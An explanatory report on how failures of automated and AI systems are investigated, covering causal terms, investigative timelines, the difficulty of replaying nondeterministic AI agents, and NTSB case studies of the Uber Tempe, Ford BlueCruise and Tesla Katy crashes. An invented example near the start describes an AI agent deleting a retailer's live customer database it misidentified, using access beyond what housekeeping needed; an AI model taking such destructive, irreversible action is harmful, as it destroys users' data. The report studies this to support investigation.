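# Investigating why AI and automated systems fail: how long it takes, how well it works and what capacity it needs

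## What does it mean to find out why an automated system failed?

Failure investigation establishes what a system did, and why, after it has caused or nearly caused harm. Transport authorities have practised it for decades. The United States created a standing investigative body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in 1967, according to the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board (USA) (NTSB)*. Countries that investigate civil aviation accidents follow a common international standard, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Investigators now also face failures of driver-assistance software, automated weapons and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. There are few established practices for investigating agents so far. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI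 Agents*, found that public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary reports, and lack most of the internal records an investigator would need to identify a cause.

The word "why" can cover a lot, as an invented example shows. A furniture retailer gives an AI agent access to its computers for routine housekeeping. On a Friday evening, an employee tells it to clear out the old test accounts. The agent lists the databases on the company's server, finds one with "old" in its name, and deletes it. The name is left over from an abandoned reorganisation, and the database holds the live records of 40,000 customers. On Saturday morning, none of them can log in.

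The simplest answer is that the agent ran a deletion on the wrong database. It did so because it misread an instruction that was meant to cover a few dozen dummy accounts. The retailer had also given the agent a login that could delete live data, which housekeeping never required. In training, the model's developer may have rewarded it for finishing tasks and seldom for stopping to ask. And a manager chose to let the agent work on the live system with nobody approving deletions. All five answers can be true at once, and each suggests a different repair by a different person.

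Ezell and colleagues sort such answers into a chain. System factors are choices in training and design, and contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent encountered in the incident. What they call cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. Their scheme has no separate place for the manager's decision, whereas the aviation taxonomy they cite as a precedent puts organisational influences at its top level. Shah (2026) warns in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent settled on it. At the retailer, the deletion command may only have completed a plan that the agent formed when it read the list of databases.

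How far back an investigator can trace a failure depends on which records were kept. The transcript is the ordered record of one agent run, including its messages, its actions and any visible reasoning. An activity log is broader and records all inputs to and outputs from the agent and its software components, including the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes instructions to the model and carries its commands to the tools. Many models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A line such as "this looks like the test data" in that reasoning would be good evidence of a misreading, but not proof, since the written reasoning does not always match what drove the action. The investigator also needs the model version, meaning the exact release that was running, because developers change their models and two releases under one product name can behave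 differently.

### Probable cause, contributing factor, root cause

Safety investigators have formal terms for the layers of an explanation, but they don't all use them the same way. A probable cause is the NTSB's formal statement of what most likely produced an accident, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) the board may find more than one. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure more likely or worse without being its immediate cause. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, reproduces the Annex 13 definition, which requires only that the accident would have been less probable, or its consequences milder, without the factor.

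The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses a more demanding definition. Under its *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed to an accident if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the accident would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66 per cent or more.

A root cause is an earlier condition, such as a design or training choice, that would prevent the failure from recurring if it were corrected. The textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* distinguishes root causes, which threaten future safety, from causal factors, which characterise a single incident. At the retailer, the deletion of a misidentified database would naturally be the probable cause, and the login that gave too much access would be a contributing factor. If anyone could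 show that training had discouraged questions, that training would be a root cause.

Investigators do not always draw the line between causes and contributing factors in the same place. The aviation news service The Air Current (2026) observed that the NTSB's probable causes have often covered only the acts just before an accident, with institutional failures listed only as contributing factors. In 2025, however, the board included a manufacturer's training and a regulator's oversight in a probable cause. IFALPA would drop the word "cause" from reports because, it argues, journalists read only that paragraph and the public takes it for blame. It counts Australia, Brazil and New Zealand among the countries that already do without the word. A formal cause can also include a failure that remains unexplained. In one helicopter accident, the NTSB gave "a loss of engine power for undetermined reasons"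 as part of its probable cause.

### Four aims, four bodies

People ask why a system failed for different purposes, and the purpose settles how much of an answer they need.

A safety board conducts safety investigations to prevent recurrence, and it keeps them separate from decisions about blame or liability. The Code of Federal Regulations describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence. A board therefore has reason to keep investigating after it finds the first sufficient explanation, since the conditions further back in the causal chain are the ones that will produce the next accident.

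A vehicle regulator can find a defect in a product without knowing why the product fails. In an enforcement bulletin on automated driving technology, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2016) wrote that a defect finding requires no engineering explanation or root cause. It can rest on the performance record alone, provided that there are more than a trivial number of failures in normal use. When engineers do know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. To order a recall, the agency must also show an unreasonable risk to safety. A regulator with similar powers over AI agents could act against the retailer's agent by counting wrongful deletions across all its users, without reading any transcripts.

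Courts decide who pays, and they can do so without finding out why the system failed. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which treats software as a product, a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. The defendant may then rebut the presumption. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It would not help the retailer, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used professionally.

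The company that runs the system wants it working again. Google's *Managing Incidents* lists engineers' priorities in order: "Stop the bleeding, restore service, and preserve the evidence for root-causing." Engineers can easily lose the evidence while they restore service. If the retailer's staff copy a backup over the damaged server and switch the agent to a newer model, customers can log in by lunchtime, but the staff will have destroyed part of the evidence.

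ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that a board and a court can reach different findings from the same evidence, even when both do their work well, because they test different relationships. The Australian board tests whether each factor contributed to the next link in the chain, and requires a likelihood of more than 66 per cent. Inquiries into responsibility generally test whether a factor contributed to the accident itself, and an Australian civil court requires more than 50 per cent. The board is therefore stricter about factors close to the accident and less strict about those further back. If a training choice is three links away from the deletion, and each link is 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, every link passes the board's test. But the likelihood that the whole chain holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the civil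 claim fails. The ATSB regards this difference as an advantage for safety work because it brings remote problems into the report. It also means that a safety report can call something a "contributing factor" even when it is less than 50 per cent likely to have contributed to the accident.

### Three clocks

The reported length of an investigation means little unless the reader knows what point it was measured to. It can be measured in three ways, which all start at the harmful act but end at different points.

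Time to detection ends when somebody notices the failure. At the retailer, that took one night because customers complained. An agent that altered prices by one per cent might go unnoticed for months.

Time to an agreed sequence of events is measured up to the point when the holders of the records accept one account of what happened and in what order. The retailer has its server's records, and the developer has the model's inputs and outputs. The times in these records may differ, or one party may withhold some of what it has. Suppose the two parties agree on an account in four days.

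Time to a supported cause ends when the evidence favours one explanation over its rivals. The ATSB's threshold of 66 per cent is a workable definition of "supported". The retailer might reach that point in seven weeks, or never. Transport investigators already report the two kinds of result separately. The ATSB's *About investigation reports* outlines a final report with the sequence of events in one part and the analysis and findings in others. The order of work explains some of the delay. ATSB investigators examine the evidence on a topic before they test hypotheses about contributing factors, and they often have to go back for more evidence after examining what they have.

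None of the clocks measures how long it takes to restore service. In Google's example of a well-run incident, the night shift contains the fault and closes the incident before starting the written analysis. A report's publication date gives only the latest date by which the board had reached its finding, and that finding may still contain the word "undetermined". When a regulator closes a file with a recall based on failure counts, the cause clock keeps running because the cause has not been found.

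### Why the fault may not come back

With ordinary software, the fastest way to find a cause supported by evidence is often to reproduce the fault. A conventional program normally does the same thing when given the same input and starting state. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) notes that programmers have long had tools that capture an entire execution and play it back. An engineer can then change one line and see whether the fault disappears. There are exceptions, such as "flaky" tests, which pass or fail on identical code depending on timing or the order of execution. AI agents usually vary in this way from one run to the next, even when the input and starting state are the same.

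A language model can give different answers to the same request partly because of random sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, and the software draws one, then repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

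The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. Different hardware can have the same effect, according to *AgentReplay* (2026). The difference is trivial in a biography, but in an agent's command one token may determine whether it uses the test database or the live one, and every later step builds on that command.

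Engineers can remove this variation if they control the machine. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed processing: a trial workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds, compared with 26 on the standard software. Shah observed that a model on a local computer also gives the same output each time if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. An outside investigator who uses a commercial model over the internet lacks this control, and some of the most advanced models may not accept a temperature setting.

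Version changes are a separate obstacle, because if the developer has replaced the model since the failure, a rerun tests a different system. Ezell and colleagues treat the exact model and system version as necessary for any reconstruction, and ask developers to keep the runtime settings too.

The agent's environment also changes, because its tools read live services. The retailer's database is gone, so an agent given the same instruction now gets a different list and may do something harmless.

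Chawla and Koul's software stores the inputs and outputs each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and can later replay the stored outputs. In a trial that used simple stand-ins instead of real models, it reproduced six recorded failures identically over 20 repetitions. A full replay of this kind never calls the model, so it can show the sequence of events but not why the model issued the command.

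To find out why a model failed, investigators have to run it many times and compare how often it misbehaves under different conditions, because a few clean reruns prove little. If an agent deletes the wrong database in one run out of fifty, twenty reruns will all come out clean about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), and an investigator would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cautions that even when the fault reappears, developers may be unable to tell whether it comes from a genuine defect, chance or a condition in the agent's environment.

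## How long do civil transport investigations take?

Investigators of transport accidents can't rerun the event either, but they have decades of practice in reconstructing it from wreckage, recordings, interviews and company documents. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the general target for finishing an investigation, and attributes the variation to the complexity of the case and the investigators' workload. Six prominent cases since 2018, three of them involving driving automation, took 12 to 25 months, with a median of 20.

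### From launch to final report

An NTSB investigation begins when the board learns of an accident and managers in the office for that mode of transport decide to investigate. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the board learned of the crash the next day and sent specialists in highway and vehicle factors, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders.

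Under its party system, the board also names manufacturers, operators and public agencies as parties to an investigation, to provide facts and expertise. Guidance from the NTSB (2024) describes the system as a way to obtain technical knowledge that the agency may lack. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on that crash lists three people in the group that examined the driving software: an NTSB investigator as chairman, the chief of staff of Uber's group and a technical adviser from Volvo.

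Less than 10 per cent of an aircraft investigation takes place on site, according to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007). After seven to 20 days, investigators turn to maintenance records, suppliers and laboratories, and the participants hold meetings for an average of six months. One investigation lasted four and a half years. The NTSB may also hold an investigative hearing, which it describes as wholly fact-finding, with no deliberation by board members.

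The board issues a preliminary report roughly a month after the accident. It contains facts collected on scene but no analysis or probable cause, and the NTSB asks journalists in its *Media Resources* not to use it to speculate about the cause. The public may then wait a long time for the docket, the file of factual reports and supporting evidence. The board released its factual account of the Tempe crash in early November 2019, as WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that week. This was nearly 20 months after the crash and less than two weeks before the board met to decide the cause.

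At the NTSB, as at the ATSB, analysis overlaps with fact gathering. NTSB staff do the analysis without the parties. However, the parties may propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations in writing, all of which join the record, according to a U.S. Coast Guard instruction on these investigations. In the largest aviation cases, a final technical review of the facts and analysis comes before the report, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification*.

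An office director then approves the report for most accidents. Reports on the most important accidents go to the five-member board, which votes on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the staff's draft, usually at a public meeting. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 18 reports that the board adopted itself that year and 1,418 whose approval it delegated.

Some work remains after the board votes. In the Tempe case, the vice chairman filed a concurring statement six days after the vote, staff were still checking the report's web links on 6 December, and the NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to the federal vehicle regulator on 11 December. The durations below end on the date of the board's finding, so they measure how long it took to reach a supported cause.

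### Six durations

| Event | Date of event | Date of finding | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car strikes pedestrian, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | 19 November 2019 | 20.0 |
| Alaska Airlines jet loses door plug, Portland | 5 January 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 17.6 |
| Ford in BlueCruise mode, San Antonio | 24 February 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 25.2 |
| Ford in BlueCruise mode, Philadelphia | 3 March 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 24.9 |
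| Containership strikes Key Bridge, Baltimore | 26 March 2024 | 18 November 2025 | 19.8 |
| Airliner and Army helicopter collide, Washington | 29 January 2025 | Late January 2026 | 12 |

BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free driving system, which steers and controls speed but still requires an attentive driver. The median of the six durations is 19.9 months. For the three automation crashes it is 24.9 months, though the NTSB decided both Ford cases at one meeting, so those two durations are hardly independent. An older case falls within the same range. A Tesla using automated controls hit a truck near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, and the NTSB reported in 2017, so the investigation took less than 20 months.

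These cases were chosen because they involved automation or drew national attention, so they aren't representative of the roughly 1,400 ordinary reports the agency finishes each year. They are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

Complexity alone evidently does not determine how long an investigation takes. The Washington collision killed 67 people, and the board's final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026). The board issued urgent recommendations 37 days after the collision, held a 33-hour hearing over three days, and voted on the cause around the first anniversary. The Ford crashes were simpler, each involving a car that hit a stationary vehicle, but each investigation took twice as long.

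### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Tempe investigation is the fullest public reconstruction in this group of a fatal failure involving a driving system still in development. Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo XC90 along a mapped route at night, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg, the 49-year-old woman who was killed, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path.

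Uber gave the investigators a summary of the recorded data. They also asked for a playback of what the sensors had registered, and built a timeline from it. Volvo's own control modules had separately recorded the car's movements, so the investigators could check the two sets of data against each other, and they matched. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

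| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
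| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in good time, but the software handled each new label badly. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It could correct these predictions using the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. As Herzberg walked steadily towards the car's path, the software repeatedly processed her as a new object with no history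 of movement. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane.

The timeline showed the changing labels, but to see why they mattered, the investigators also needed to know Uber's design, including the rule that discarded the history. The design also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Even with the right label, the software would have had to infer the crossing from her measured speed and direction.

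The one-second delay before the alarm was also designed into the software, which held back braking after recognising an emergency while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision with a deceleration of no more than 7 metres per second squared, increasing by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full permitted braking at that rate takes 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5), but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency. It could not avoid the crash, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Even the small loss of speed in the table began because the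 car was preparing for a planned right turn.

The NTSB examined the labels themselves in less depth. It linked the failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk, and otherwise observed that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. It did not trace why the software alternated between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It could still reach a finding because it had established what followed from each label and which other safeguards were missing.

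Uber had arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

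Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed. This version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the revised software would have handled the situation, but it doesn't show that discarding the history caused the crash, because Uber had made other changes too.

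Investigators also had to check the operator's account. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes of the drive. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that a television programme was playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. The cabin video showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds.

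The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by the phone. It listed three contributing factors within Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing.

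The evidence on Uber came from interviews and company records, and almost none of it was in the log. The group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017, it cut each car's crew from two people to one. Supervisors could review cabin video but rarely did, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Yet the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its own training included pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The board therefore treated the software's mistake as a foreseeable limitation of a test system, one that Uber should have covered with other safeguards.

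### Where the months go

Dates in the Tempe reports show roughly how the work was spread out. Four days after the crash, police drove the car towards an officer with a bicycle at the same place and time of day, and could see her from 637 feet. In June 2018, the city counted pedestrians on that stretch of road at the investigators' request. Uber's simulation used software from September 2018, and the company's changes to its testing programme took effect that December. The investigators searched the recall database in March 2019. The factual report on the automation describes Uber's testing as of 31 August 2019, less than 12 weeks before the vote. Gathering facts and writing factual reports therefore took up most of the 20 months, though the dates don't show how many of those months anyone spent actively working on the case.

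The annual report to Congress gives more direct evidence of delay. It lists 16 investigations that had passed 12 months and had gone to the board for consideration, with a reason for each. The reason is "prioritization of resources" for 11 of them, technical complexity for four, and both for one. The 11 include all eight highway cases, among them the two Ford crashes.

The investigations of two other March 2024 highway crashes on the same list, in Millstone, West Virginia, and Rushville, Illinois, took 25 and 24 months. The Ford investigations took about as long, so there is little sign that the driving software added much to the wait. Queueing is the best-supported explanation for how long highway cases take, and it would also fit the speed of the Washington investigation. But the agency gives only a short phrase for each case and no breakdown by stage, so the same phrase could cover a wait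 for a laboratory, an investigator or an editor.

Drafting and formal review probably account for less of the time. The Tempe case reached the board within weeks of the latest facts in the automation report, and the recommendations came three weeks after the vote. However, there is no public record of how long staff worked on the draft before the board received the case, and that work could have overlapped with the end of the fact gathering.

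### What investigators can know within a month

Vehicle data can settle a narrow question within days, as a crash in Katy, Texas, shows. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the authorities he had been using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Three days later, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB opened an investigation on 24 June, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026).

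The NTSB released its preliminary findings on 15 July, 26 days after the crash, on its page *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). According to a passage quoted by the local news site Covering Katy, data recovered from the car showed that the driver had overridden the system "by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%". The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The two accounts are less opposed than they first seemed, since a driver can only override a system that is on. The data settled whether the driver or the software was commanding the acceleration. Covering Katy described the finding as independent corroboration of Tesla's statement, but Tesla and the NTSB were both relying on data from the same car, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate recordings would be.

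The data did not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he said he had switched the system on while changing the music and then passed out. He never touched the brake in the final minutes. A fully pressed accelerator is consistent with a medical emergency, mistaking the pedal for the brake, or a deliberate act, and each would call for a different remedy. Investigators would also have to ask whether the car should have detected an unresponsive driver or limited his speed on a 30 mph street. The NTSB said at the outset that it would examine driver engagement and how the automation performed.

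Others drew conclusions sooner. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the preliminary report, and Avila's family had already sued both him and Tesla. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) presented the report as suggesting that the software was not to blame. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the NTSB had found that the driver "caused" the crash, but a preliminary report cannot determine cause.

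Basic facts take longer to establish when the car is badly damaged. After a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, on 17 April 2021, the NTSB (2021) published a preliminary report within 23 days and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. The NTSB (2021) did not announce until October that someone had been in the driver's seat. Investigators established this from a forensic examination of the steering wheel and from the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash.

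The Ford cases show how much a final report can add to preliminary findings. In its preliminary account of the San Antonio crash, the NTSB determined from vehicle data that BlueCruise was in use. In its final report on the Philadelphia crash, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, the board found that the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, and that both mattered alongside overreliance on the system. The car was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the board named Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise as a contributing factor because it permitted such speeds.

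In the Katy case, the board told Bloomberg to expect a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. On that schedule, the finding of probable cause is due between June 2027 and June 2028.

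## Can investigators get records that the manufacturer holds?

In the Katy case, investigators knew within a month how far the driver had pressed the accelerator, because the car had recorded it and they could get the recording. Other investigators have had more difficulty. In one of the two Ford crashes, the computer that ran BlueCruise stored nothing about the impact, and in both crashes the NTSB needed Ford to decode the available data. In a Florida lawsuit against Tesla, the plaintiffs recovered a key file five years after the car had sent the company a copy.

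### What the recorders keep

Investigators have the best access to records in aviation. US rules require airliners to carry a flight data recorder, which keeps at least 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which has traditionally kept two hours of sound. Both have crash-resistant cases, and the NTSB reads them in its own laboratory. But the voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet that lost its door plug had recorded over the event because nobody cut its power in time.

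A car's event data recorder covers a much shorter period. It is usually in the airbag control module, and it saves data when a sudden change in acceleration suggests a crash. In the Fords, it kept the last five seconds of speed, steering, braking and accelerator use. US law does not require cars to have such a recorder, though NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles had the capability. If a car has one, the law regulates what it must store and requires the manufacturer to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Police forces extracted the data themselves in both Ford crashes. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the period that recorders must cover before a crash from five seconds to 20, but it added no requirements about automation.

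The Fords also had two computers that stored data on driver assistance. One tracked the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column. The other ran BlueCruise and processed signals from the radar and the road-facing camera. In addition, Ford collected data wirelessly, with the owner's consent, through two programmes called Telematic One and Telematic Two. The NTSB found large differences in what each source contained:

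| Source | Designed to keep | Who could read it | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | 5 seconds before impact | Police | Recorded the crash | Recorded the crash |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds before and 1 second after; one photograph of the driver | Ford, with a tool from its supplier | Recorded the crash | Recorded the crash |
| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds before and 3.8 seconds after; six small images of the road | Ford | Nothing | Recorded the crash |
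| Telematic One | Driving data once a second on mapped highways | Ford | Ended 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in gaze and alerts, from a random sample of cars | Ford | Ended 6 seconds before impact | Ended 23 seconds before impact |

### Gaps in the two crash records

Because the BlueCruise module in San Antonio was blank, investigators could not establish whether the car's sensors had detected the stationary Honda, what the system's confidence level was, or whether it had issued a collision warning. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the module from saving data. But police photographs and body-camera video showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had power. The NTSB never found out why the module had failed.

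The driver-monitoring module filled part of the gap. Its data showed that in the last five seconds the driver glanced at the road three times, for one second in total, and otherwise looked at the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. Yet the module classified him as attentive, because the system counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. If the module had stored only this classification and not the glances, investigators would have had a record of an attentive driver.

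In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module did record the crash. Two seconds before impact, it was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead. It then registered no vehicle for more than a second, until it detected a stationary one 15 metres away with 0.4 seconds left. The car did not brake because the module's confidence score for that detection was zero, and emergency braking required a score of five. However, another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, and two seconds of data were too few to show whether that car had hidden them from the Ford until the last moment.

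The eye-tracking data from Philadelphia were misleading. According to the module, the driver looked at the road for the full five seconds, with high confidence. The single photograph showed her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. In November 2024, at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, investigators had another driver sit in the same model and hold a phone in the position shown in the photograph. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. Investigators needed both the photograph and the experiment to see that the gaze data could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching her phone.

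No Ford source recorded whether the car's speed-limiting cruise control was on, or what speed limit the car had detected. The board's criticism of how Ford combined speed management with BlueCruise is therefore based on the systems' design, not on a record of their settings that night.

### How Ford learned of the crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after 32 days, when the NTSB called. A state police officer had asked the NTSB whether it had experience with BlueCruise.

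Ford's wireless programmes did not transmit basic signs of a crash, such as whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car had a separate feature that calls the emergency services, and it began a call about two seconds after impact. Ford had a log of that call, but the log did not show that BlueCruise was on. The calling feature is off by default, and the police in San Antonio received no such call.

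These delays also affect the regulator's data. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the event. The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer learns of the crash, so a company doesn't have to report a crash it never learns of.

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35 and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its cases from data its cars transmitted, while Ford learned of at most two that way. Differences in the number of cars are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because more than half the model-year 2023 vehicles from nine other large manufacturers had the features that make up partial automation. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect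 the full extent of such crashes. A safety ranking based on these counts would partly reflect how well each manufacturer detects crashes.

### What the board recommended and how Ford responded

The board asked NHTSA to require three changes in new cars with partial automation. Driver monitoring should detect repeated short glances away from the road and attention to a phone held in the driver's line of sight. The cars should notify the manufacturer of any crash that the manufacturer must report. Their event data recorders should store whether the automation was available, engaged or prevented from engaging, along with any alerts the driver received and any system faults.

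The NTSB had been asking for such data since 2017, after the Tesla crash near Williston. NHTSA planned a first step towards a rule in late 2024 but abandoned it in 2025. The NTSB has now closed its 2017 recommendations, judging the response to them unacceptable, and it gave its new recommendation on recorders the status "unacceptable response" from the start. The European Union already has a rule. According to the NTSB, it requires new passenger cars to record the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash, which in practice covers partial automation.

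The two recommendations to Ford asked the company to improve its driver monitoring, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. Neither concerned records. In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026), Ford promised to take them "under serious consideration" and said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB found no earlier mechanical defect in either car, but it listed several deficiencies in how Ford had implemented the system. The module that saved no data in San Antonio is also at least an unexplained equipment failure. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to the Reuters journalist David Shepardson.

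### The party system's bargain

Ford was a party to both investigations. A party takes part in the fact-finding and sees evidence early, which can help it to correct a fault before the final report. In return, it provides data, tools and engineers, and may not publish what it learns without the NTSB's permission. This rule is meant to stop a company from releasing favourable pieces of evidence before anyone has checked them, but it applies only once an investigation has opened. Tesla, for example, made its public statement about the accelerator in the Katy crash two days before the NTSB opened its inquiry.

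The Ford cases are good evidence for the bargain. Ford's technicians helped remove the modules, and the company obtained a tool from its supplier and decrypted the contents. For the test in Dearborn, it connected a display that let investigators watch the eye-tracking system's classifications live. Ford also gave the NTSB its staff's notes from a conversation with the San Antonio driver about two weeks after the crash. The driver later declined, through his lawyer, to speak to the board. The NTSB acknowledged that without Ford's help neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

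The NTSB had less success with subpoenas in the same investigation. The driver had a second phone with an internet-based number that belonged to Google. The NTSB exchanged emails with the company and sent multiple subpoena requests, but it had received no data when it published its report two years after the crash. This case shows why a board with a limited staff might prefer a cooperative manufacturer to a legal fight, although one case does not show that subpoenas usually fail.

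Critics object that the company decoding the evidence may later have to defend itself against it in court. The parties take no part in the NTSB's analysis, but a manufacturer can influence the facts that the analysis relies on when it extracts data, decodes them and explains what is missing. Ford may have suggested the power failure in good faith, but investigators could challenge that explanation only because police cameras happened to film the hazard lights.

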